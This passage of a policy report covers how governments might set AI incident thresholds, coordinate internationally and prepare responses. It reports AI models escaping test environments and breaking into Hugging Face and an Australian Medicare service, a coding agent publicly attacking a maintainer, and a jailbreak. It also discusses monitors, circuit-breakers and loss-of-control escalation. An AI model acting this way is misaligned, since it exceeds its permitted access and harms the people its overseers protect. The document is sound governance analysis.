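The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert so that countries can help or share information, or discards it. For each of ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

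| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news | Escalate |
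| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed AI involvement | Discard |
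| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged a user's violent conversations, and the user later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the spying campaign. The Grok images and the psychological harm also met the criteria, but only when many small events were grouped together. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping allowed both cases to pass the severity test, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Another assessor who applied the scale strictly might not have escalated them.

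Of the discarded cases, the school shooting matters most for planning responses to warnings, because OpenAI allegedly had a credible signal of danger and did not pass it on. The case failed the criteria at the first step because AI had not caused the shooting and had only offered a chance to detect the danger. That fits the criteria's purpose of sorting AI incidents, but a government that relied on them would need a separate rule for companies that learn of a danger and do not report it. The first step could also cause delay in a case like the ricin plot, where an assessor who has to establish causation before considering the immediate triggers may lose days while investigators search the suspect's chat history.

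Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults that lead rules to miss warnings.

A threshold can require confirmed harm before escalation, but a developer may see a model help with a weapon and never learn what the user did next. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm occurs when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. They slightly understate the problem with stolen weights in California because they cite the definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which also counts property damage. The definition that governs reporting requires death or bodily injury.

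Rules can also fail by treating every incident separately. A single fake image might rate level 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them together reach 4 or 5. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

A third fault is a legal test that nobody can apply in practice. To decide whether an incident breached EU duties protecting fundamental rights, a developer would have to list all those duties, work out what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's figures are easy to apply but exclude many serious incidents, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. DORA lies in between, with several modest figures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours and losses above €100,000.

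Finally, some harms happen continuously rather than as separate events. Chatbots may worsen some users' mental health every day in every country, so a trigger for cross-border harm would fire either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of such harm and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Nobody can do this yet, because developers define such harms differently and publish occasional studies instead of continuous figures.

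Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the test's ten incidents cannot represent every risk, that they considered the law only as it stood in April 2026, and that other assessors might judge the cases differently. The same team also wrote and applied the criteria. Because the incidents had already attracted attention, the test can reveal missed warnings but provides almost no information about how many false alarms the criteria would produce in a year of ordinary reports.

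### From a vague trigger to a testable one

Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, advise drafters to test thresholds against realistic cases to find unworkable ones, and to choose measurable substitutes before an incident happens. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good candidate for this test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it, one of which is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Competent evaluators could disagree about "many", "hardened" and "critical", and about whether a hint from an engineer counts as intervention.

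A government could make this testable in four steps. The numbers below are invented, and experts would have to choose the real ones.

1. **Name the evidence.** An AI security institute keeps a secret list of 20 widely used programs with all current security updates. Evaluators switch off the model's safeguards, give it one instruction and leave it for 48 hours with a fixed computing budget. An exploit counts if it takes control of a test machine and works again when the evaluators repeat it. The institute also publishes a practice list of similar programs for developers to use.
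2. **Name the judge.** The developer tests first, but the institute's result decides. Before an official withdraws a model from users, a second team must confirm the result with different programs.
3. **Set the deadlines.** The developer has 24 hours to report, the institute has seven days to test, and a named official then has 24 hours to decide.
4. **Choose a default.** If the institute has no clear result after seven days, or the teams disagree, the developer may not give the model to new users for 14 days.

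The trigger might then read:

> A developer must notify the institute within 24 hours if a model takes control of at least one program on the practice list. The institute must test the model within seven days. If the model takes control of five or more programs on the secret list, the named official must choose a response option within 24 hours. If the result is late or disputed, the developer may not widen access for 14 days. The official may extend this period once, with written reasons.

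The reporting margin is the difference between one program and five. The default resembles what OpenAI did in August. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, 25 days later and after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. Had the redrafted trigger applied from 7 August, the institute's seven days and the 14-day restriction would have run out on 28 August, four days before the confirmation, so the official would have needed the extension.

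The choice of judge matters as much as the numbers. In November OpenAI announced that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the arrangements, which cover conflicts of interest and disputes. Such groups could be the second team in the redraft, but they should not be the only judge because they depend on OpenAI for access.

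### What precision costs

The redrafted trigger is much narrower than the original. A model that made a skilled hacker five times as productive, but needed advice every hour, would score zero. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, made a similar objection to OpenAI's lower "High" threshold, because AI might help human attackers enormously before it could automate their work. The redraft would also not have helped in June, because evaluators test the model with its safeguards off and would get the same result whether or not Amazon had found a jailbreak. A government would need another trigger for failed safeguards, and a third for models that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

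Developers can also game a precise test. Keeping the real list secret makes it harder to train a model to fail, but a developer could still keep a model just below the threshold, at four programs out of 20, and nobody can be sure that a model with that score is safe.

Maintaining the test is also expensive. Every time a model breaks into a program on the list, the institute has to tell the software's maker, who will repair the flaw, and evaluators must check that the test is still equally hard. Without maintenance, the test will soon measure the wrong thing. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of which models and developers the law covers, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident or its figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

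Frequent revision is also risky. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached the thresholds. Experience with real models may well have revealed faults in the old wording. But if a developer can change a threshold just as it begins to bind, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer is correcting the threshold or weakening it. A government should therefore set the dates for revising its own triggers in advance, and keep the old wording in force for any model already being tested.

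Anthropic avoids some of these problems by asking for a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying which test will decide the question. This leaves room for dangers that nobody foresaw. The company admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. An official with 24 hours to decide would also have trouble judging a long safety argument, but could read the result of a 20-program test in a minute.

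Precise wording is therefore most useful for reports and short delays, where speed matters and a mistake does little harm. For dangers outside the list, a government could add a broad clause that lets a named official impose the same 14-day restriction after explaining the danger in writing. Withdrawing a model under that clause should still require confirmation from a second team, even though the first team may have had to devise its test only days earlier.

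## How governments could agree on shared thresholds

A country with a well-written threshold is still exposed to models that other countries allow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds for when the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Two and a half years later, governments still have no common threshold for a dangerous AI model.

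### What became of the Seoul promise

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives two examples of AI capabilities that could pose a severe risk. One is meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Hacking is not one of the examples, although it was at issue in all three of the 2026 warnings. The July break-in might still have counted as evading oversight.

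In a statement agreed in Seoul, ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on identifying risk thresholds. The statement did not oblige countries to adopt the same thresholds, or to do anything when a model crossed one. It was weaker than the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* suggested when it announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the statement.

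The Paris summit dropped the subject of thresholds. A draft of its closing statement, published in Transformer's *Leaked*, noted the voluntary commitments made at Seoul but did not mention thresholds, and neither did the final text. China was among the 61 countries that signed the final text, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, but the United States and Britain refused. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety.

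Across the three summits, the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable models, signed the same text only once, in Delhi in February 2026. That declaration, which 86 countries supported, had no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The White House official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*.

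### Other attempts to draw a common line

The Seoul ministers also wanted their AI security institutes to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines together. This part of the plan has gone better. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, reports that the institutes have formed an international network that works on benchmarks and runs joint tests. These tests can show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. But the institutes mainly do research and give advice, and none can commit its government to act on a result.

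Scientists have gone further than ministers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together leading researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. In Venice that September, they recommended an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions, including tripwires. These proposals show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on which kinds of danger matter. However, the participants did not specify what test result would show that a model had crossed a line, and they were not speaking for their governments.

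In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called on governments to agree on global red lines for AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, there is no sign of an agreement.

The most practical progress has come from direct talks between Washington and Beijing. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start discussions on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). At their next meeting, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council used "AI" instead of "SI" for both (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

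Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments had agreed to warn each other. But a week after Bessent's speech, neither had said publicly what counted as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

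### Why an uncertain danger point defeats cooperation

Economists study this kind of problem with a threshold game. Suppose ten states must together make enough effort to prevent a disaster in which each would lose 20. The effort might be testing models thoroughly or holding back dangerous ones, and a state loses 1 for each unit it contributes. If everyone knows the threshold is 100 units, each state can contribute 10. A state that dropped out would save 10 but lose 20, so it has reason to do its share as long as it expects the others to do theirs. If it expects them to do nothing, it will do nothing either, because no state would give up 100 to avoid losing 20. The states can therefore cooperate without being forced, provided they can reassure one another that they will contribute.

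Now suppose they know only that the necessary amount lies somewhere in a range of width w, with every point equally likely. Within that range, one more unit of effort lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. If L is the loss to each state, the extra unit saves that state L/w on average, and it saves n states nL/w. If a unit costs c, it is worth making

for one state, if L/w > c

for the group, if nL/w > c

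| Width of the range | One unit saves one state | One unit saves all ten | Who gains from effort that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | Each state, and the group |
| 50 | 0.4 | 4 | Only the group |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | Only the group |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.8 | Nobody |

With ten states and a loss of 20, effort is worthwhile for the group but not for any one state when the width is between 20 and 200. So each state would like the others to make the effort.

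#### The experiments

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea with real money, in experiments on climate cooperation published in 2012 and 2014. They put players in groups of ten and gave each player 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips were worth 10 cents each if kept, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

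Most groups reached the threshold when players knew it was 150 chips. When players knew only that it was between 100 and 200, contributions fell sharply and disaster became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some games could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference.

In the later paper, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Contributing a €1 chip costs a player 95 cents, because 5 cents come back. By the formula above, contributing should stop being worthwhile once the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. The players behaved much as the formula predicts. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was 10 chips wide (145 to 155), but cooperation broke down when it was 20 chips wide (140 to 160) or wider.

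This result gives less reason to hope that steady scientific progress will gradually bring governments together. Halving the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 50 would still have left it too wide for the players to cooperate.

#### How far this applies to AI

Mengesha cites the experiments to support sharing plans, arguing that doubt about what others will do destroys cooperation. That is true when states know the danger point fairly precisely. But when the range of possible danger points is wide, a state in the model gains by holding back no matter what the others do, so learning their plans would not change its decision. It would need another reason to act, such as a penalty or a threat by the others to stop cooperating.

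Governments can agree on a threshold and on how they will respond if one of them crosses it, even though they cannot choose the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Such an agreement can give each government a reason to stay below the threshold. Suppose two states each promise to hold back models above a certain test score for as long as the other does the same. Each then knows which step would end the other's restraint, even though neither knows which step would cause a disaster. This works only if each state can tell when the other has crossed the threshold.

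The experiments also differ from AI policy. Only a handful of countries build the most capable models, which should help. With two states instead of ten, only widths between 20 and 40 make effort worthwhile for the pair but not for either state individually. But a state that holds back a model may fall behind its rival as well as lose the income from the model. If that doubles the cost of effort, each state stops making an effort at a width of 10 instead of 20.

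The players' efforts in the game are also added together, so one player can make up for another who does too little. With AI, a single model released without safeguards might cause the disaster however careful everyone else had been. Barrett and Dannenberg also gave all their players the same range for the danger point, whereas governments disagree about whether there is one. The experiments are good evidence that vague thresholds undermine cooperation among people who can only talk to each other, but much weaker evidence about governments, which deal with each other for decades and can sign treaties.

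### Diseases, reactors and asteroids

Countries already share thresholds for some other dangers, and three of these systems work in quite different ways.

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must always notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Each country has a contact point that WHO can reach at any time.

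The short list removes any argument about the most dangerous cases, and the questions cover diseases that nobody has yet seen. WHO can also act on unofficial reports, including news stories, and ask the government to verify them within 24 hours. This matters because governments have a reason to stay silent, since reporting an outbreak may lose them tourists and exports, and WHO cannot punish those that report late.

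An AI version might require governments to report any theft of model weights, any model that has escaped its developer's control, and any confirmed case of a model helping someone with a biological weapon. For anything else, governments would decide whether to report by answering questions about severity and spread. Gomez and colleagues built their criteria for AI incidents in much the same way. This approach would be harder to apply to AI capabilities than to diseases, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox with a standard test, but no comparable test exists for a dangerous model.

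Countries rate nuclear events on a shared scale, known as INES, that runs from 0 to 7. Each step up represents an event about ten times as severe. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Experts consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems. Because safety system failures count, the scale also covers near misses. A fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain in 1989 released no radioactive material, but it disabled so many safety systems that the event is rated level 3. The AI incident laws in California and New York would mostly not cover a comparable AI event.

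INES is much less useful for deciding what to do. The country where the event happens chooses the rating, and an accurate one takes time. Japan rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 5 a week after it began, and didn't raise it to level 7, the maximum, until April. The authorities had already evacuated the area by then. A separate treaty requires countries to warn others when a release of radioactive material might cross a border and could be significant for another state's safety, but it gives no figure for what is significant.

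The asteroid system comes closest to a trigger set in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Space agencies should begin planning a deflection mission if an object larger than about 50 metres has a greater than 1 per cent chance of hitting within 50 years. Countries should prepare on the ground if an object larger than about 20 metres has a greater than 10 per cent chance of hitting within 20 years.

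The rule was tested in 2025. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 just after Christmas, and in late January they estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across and had a little over a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The network issued its warning on 29 January. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February, and within a week new observations had cut it to a few thousandths of 1 per cent.

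The calculated chance of impact rose and then suddenly fell without anyone having made a mistake. More observations narrow the region through which an asteroid might pass. While the Earth remains inside that region, it takes up a growing share of it, so the calculated chance rises until the Earth either falls outside the region or is found to be in the asteroid's path. With a 1 per cent threshold, nearly all warnings will be false. That is sensible when the immediate response is to point more telescopes at the object, but it would be a very poor rule for evacuating a city.

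The asteroid rule also works because several centres independently calculate the odds using observations that anyone can check, and because no country gains by hiding an asteroid. Neither is true of AI, but governments could still copy the practice of taking a modest action at a very low threshold. For example, they might agree to run a joint test whenever one institute thought there was a small chance that a model had a dangerous capability, and to take more disruptive action only on stronger evidence.

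### Four ways to agree

The least demanding agreement would cover definitions alone. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that countries adopt compatible categories of incident, ask for the same information in reports and accept credible test results from one another. This would benefit governments as well as companies that sell AI in dozens of countries. The same event might now be a "serious incident" in Europe and not count as an incident in California. Common definitions would let officials compare information quickly, as INES does for reactors. States could probably accept them soon, because they would not oblige anyone to report incidents or act on them.

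Mutual notification goes further, and the US-China channel is an attempt at it. Its main benefit may be preventing a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, China might reasonably take it for an attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, but argues that the US and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice.

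A case like this has already happened between friendly countries. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Without a list of events that always require notice, an American official who heard of such a case would have to decide whether it was serious enough to mention to the other government. Officials also could not give notice of an incident they had not heard about from the company, so a duty for governments to notify each other depends on a domestic duty for developers to report incidents.

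#### A registry of plans

Governments could also show each other what they intend to do. Mengesha proposes a registry of if-then plans. An independent panel with rotating membership would choose a set of scenarios, and each participant would file a plan for each one. The body running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans, and participants would practise them in tabletop exercises. Many people could see the scenarios, but only the participants and the body running the registry could see the plans.

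Suppose one scenario is a stolen model running on rented servers in several countries. Country A files a plan to have its cloud companies shut the servers down within six hours. Country B writes that it would need a court order, which takes two days. The thief could then keep the model running by moving it from A to B. The registry could let officials discover this before a real theft, while B still had time to prepare a faster procedure.

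Mengesha thinks a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now and proposes starting within one country, or with a pair such as the United States and Britain. The plans would have to be compatible but not identical. This is a sensible way to begin, though it would leave out the governments between which misunderstanding is most dangerous. Mengesha also acknowledges that participants might file impressive plans they could not carry out, that companies or agencies might influence the choice of scenarios, and that officials might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Exercises would help with the last problem because they would quickly reveal practical failures, such as nobody answering the phone.

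#### Draft agreements kept ready

Wilkinson and colleagues think a binding agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible today. They want governments to draft one anyway and keep it ready for a crisis, when opposition may briefly weaken. States would settle the scope, main obligations and technical language in advance, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement until later. The draft would be divided into separate parts so that governments could use the ones that suited the crisis. It would include red lines and, where possible, rely on existing bodies to carry it out.

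The main precedent cited is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigeration. A full draft led by the United States had existed for years before enough countries were willing to support it, so negotiators could move relatively quickly once they were. The negotiators had also tried out ideas in informal discussions, without committing their governments.

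The Kigali Amendment supports drafting early, but it offers little evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster produced it. It also changed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a treaty that almost every country had already joined. An AI draft would have no such treaty to amend. Still, preparing one would take little work compared with the time it might save, and governments would learn which words they cannot agree on. The United States and China could start by discussing what to call the technology.

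The draft could go out of date faster than one about refrigerants. A red line written in early 2024 would probably have used tests that leading models now pass easily. Governments would do better to keep the obligations in the draft fixed and let the institutes update the tests every few months.

### Rivalry, secrecy and verification

All four approaches depend on governments that have strong reasons not to cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States gains little from limiting its companies by treaty, since it can regulate them at home whenever it chooses. They also argue that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights or training methods. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also cite competition to build the best models and accusations of AI theft as obstacles. Anton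 Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that advanced AI is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent in China, that nothing forces those countries to listen to anyone else.

Each country may also fear that the other will exploit whatever it learns. The former American officials in Chow's article favour talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials may be wary of talks for the same reason. A rival warned that a model has found a way into widely used software would learn that the model exists and that the software is weak. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Governments could, for instance, report the type of incident, the systems affected and whether it is continuing, without explaining how the model caused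 it.

Governments could also abuse shared thresholds. A government could propose a threshold just above what its own models can do, so that it constrained only a more advanced rival. It could send alarming notices about a foreign company's model to damage the company's sales, or delay a notice and claim that it was still investigating. Once dozens of countries have agreed on a threshold, any of them may be able to block a change, even if the threshold has turned out to be wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly complain that the need for consensus at the United Nations tends to reduce a text to whatever nobody objects to. These are good reasons to attach only modest duties to the first shared thresholds and to have those thresholds expire on a set date.

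Verification is the hardest problem. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a developer can run a dangerous model in a data centre that looks like any other. Governments struggle to check even the companies on their own territory. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major companies spend in a week. They suggest that outsiders could monitor how public models behave, much as financial regulators look for unusual trading. That would reveal nothing about unreleased models, and both the July break-in and the employees' warnings in November concerned such models.

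Agreements to report incidents need much less verification than agreements to hold back powerful models. A country that fails to report an incident takes a risk if the victims can trace the attack, and a reputation for honest warnings helps a country convince others that an attack was an accident. It can therefore make sense to notify a rival without trusting it. However, a country could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a promise to hold back a powerful model. Governments can agree on notification now, but mutual restraint will probably have to wait until they can inspect each other's models without stealing them.

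### When a shock leads to an agreement

Some researchers expect an AI disaster to overcome these objections. Past disasters have sometimes done so.

| Shock | What countries agreed afterwards | What was there before |
|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island**, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but almost no harm outside the plant |
| **Ozone hole**, discovered in 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, in 1987 | A UN framework and substitutes for the chemicals |
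| **Chernobyl**, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | The IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member |
| **Financial crisis**, 2007–08 | The Financial Stability Board and new capital rules | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 |
| **Fukushima**, 2011 | A plan that was not binding | The IAEA and the conventions signed after Chernobyl |
| **WannaCry**, 2017 | Very little, beyond clearer norms on attacking hospitals | No international body with authority |
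| **COVID-19**, from 2019 | A pandemic agreement with weak commitments | WHO, without powers of enforcement |

Wilkinson and colleagues examined the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, using published accounts and interviews. They concluded that a shock is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts and there are already institutions that can act.

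The financial crisis fits well because banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Their governments therefore wanted similar things, and they could work through existing bodies. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

WannaCry was a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In one day in May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but no international body had the authority to reorganise the response of every country.

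COVID-19 caused far more harm than either. Countries officially reported more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million. Yet countries argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The agreement they later adopted has only vague or non-binding commitments on sharing vaccines and financing preparations.

The other cases suggest that harm across borders matters a great deal. The IAEA already existed when the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened. But fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Other countries could see that a duty to report such accidents was missing, and one of the two conventions created it. Fukushima was a level 7 accident, like Chernobyl, but by then that duty existed, and most of the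 damage was in Japan.

Seven cases cannot establish which conditions are essential, partly because researchers choose famous examples and look for causes already knowing how each one ended. An existing institution isn't enough, since WHO already existed when COVID-19 spread in 2020. But it does seem to speed up negotiations, because negotiators at the IAEA could start drafting within weeks of Chernobyl without first arguing about where to meet.

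AI currently meets few of these conditions. No international body has both the technical expertise and the standing to bring rival governments together. The cause of an AI incident may also be unclear for some time. In July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first whose model was responsible, although both are American companies with strong reasons to find out. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the American and Chinese governments might have spent those days accusing each other.

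The warnings of 2026 may nevertheless have had some effect. The Beijing summit took place about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the agreement on an incident channel came two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The dates do not prove a connection, and both governments had other reasons to talk. But the agreement resembles the first step after Chernobyl, when states agreed to warn each other before they agreed on much else. The nuclear treaty could omit a numerical threshold because radiation that crosses a border is easy to recognise and measure. An AI channel needs a more explicit list of incidents to report, and the governments could write a short one now, starting with escaped models, stolen weights and intrusions into each other's public services.

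## The response options a government can prepare

An official who receives a warning through an incident channel still needs a way to respond. In June 2026 American officials responded to a jailbreak with export controls, which were poorly suited to the problem. A government that has prepared several options can match its response to the evidence and begin with steps that do little damage if the warning turns out to be false.

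### Nine options

| Option | What it achieves | Who carries it out | Speed | Reversible? | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closer monitoring** | Detects misuse or an escape sooner | Developer | Hours, if the tools exist | Yes | Users, who lose some privacy |
| **Independent retesting** | Confirms or refutes the finding | AI security institute or another outside team | Days to weeks | Yes | Outsiders, if the model escapes from the test |
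| **Private warning** | Lets exposed organisations protect themselves | Regulator or cyber agency | Hours | No | Organisations left off the list |
| **Help for defenders** | Closes weaknesses before attackers use them | Cyber agency, developers and software makers | Weeks to months | Rarely necessary | Few people, unless a helper misuses the model |
| **Tighter security for weights** | Makes theft harder | Developer and its cloud company | Days for simple steps, months for the rest | Yes | Staff whose work slows down |
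| **Restricted access** | Keeps the model from most attackers | Developer | Hours to days | Yes | Customers, including defenders left off the list |
| **Delayed release** | Gives time for tests and repairs | Developer | At once, before launch | Yes | Developer and waiting customers |
| **Pause in training** | Postpones a stronger model | Developer | Days | Yes, but not the lost time | Developer, if its rivals continue |
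| **Shutdown** | Ends all use of a hosted model | Developer or its cloud company | Hours | Yes | Everyone who depends on the model |

The speeds are rough estimates, based partly on the cases of 2026. Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of receiving the June order. Tightening its security took far longer, with a major effort that began in early April and most teams meeting their targets by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. If a government waits until the day of a warning to ask for better weight security, most of the improvements will come too late.

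Retesting can be dangerous because evaluators often reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator had wrongly left a test environment connected to the internet. Five days later the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic now asks evaluators to seal the test environment, check the seal before every evaluation and run a monitor that can end the test. An institute that expects to retest a model within days therefore needs to have a sealed environment ready.

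Help for defenders has to start early because repairs are slow. Microsoft urges governments and companies to strengthen defences in the time between a breakthrough at the frontier and its wider spread. To defend against cyberattacks, they could fix software flaws faster, strengthen important open-source software and give more defenders AI tools. To defend against biological weapons, companies that make DNA could more carefully check their customers and the sequences those customers order. Restricting access or delaying a release gives defenders time for this work, but achieves much less if nobody does it.

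Officials should consider pausing training when a warning concerns what the next model may be able to do, or when training itself seems to be producing dangerous behaviour. A pause does nothing about a model that already exists. OpenAI had already built the research system that did most of the damage to Hugging Face in July, so pausing work on its successor would not have stopped the attack.

### Automatic brakes and deliberate escalation

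*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to accidents and to systems that resist control. If many AI agents are interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, officials won't have time to meet, so an automatic circuit-breaker should stop the agents, as stock exchanges halt trading. If a system is deliberately working against its operators, it may adapt to their actions, so officials should authorise each step and escalate until they have contained it.

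OpenAI has since installed something close to a circuit-breaker. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. In June, employees had looked at an alert and let the test continue. The new system protects against unanswered alerts, but perhaps not against an employee who wrongly dismisses one. Microsoft wants high-risk systems to have a tested safety brake that operates from outside the model.

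Gruetzemacher's most severe measures go well beyond the nine options. They include cutting off parts of the internet, denying computing power and, at the extreme, shutting down electricity supplies to prevent an even worse outcome. Nothing that happened in 2026 would have justified that. But Gruetzemacher's rule that officials should remove the threat before they relax containment also applies to smaller incidents. An escaped model may have left dormant copies on other machines, and these could start running once the restrictions end.

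### When the weights are already public

Most of these options assume that the developer runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch users, refuse some of them or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model privately, change it and pass it on, even after the original download page is taken down. Anyone who steals the weights can do the same, which is why Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to make sure that developers had strong protections before building sufficiently capable systems.

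Once a model's weights are published, a government can no longer delay the release, and monitoring, restricted access, weight security and shutdown become largely useless. Cloud companies could still refuse to run a model known to be dangerous, but people with their own hardware could run it anyway. Retesting, private warnings and help for defenders still work. Pausing training can prevent a stronger successor, but it cannot recall the published model.

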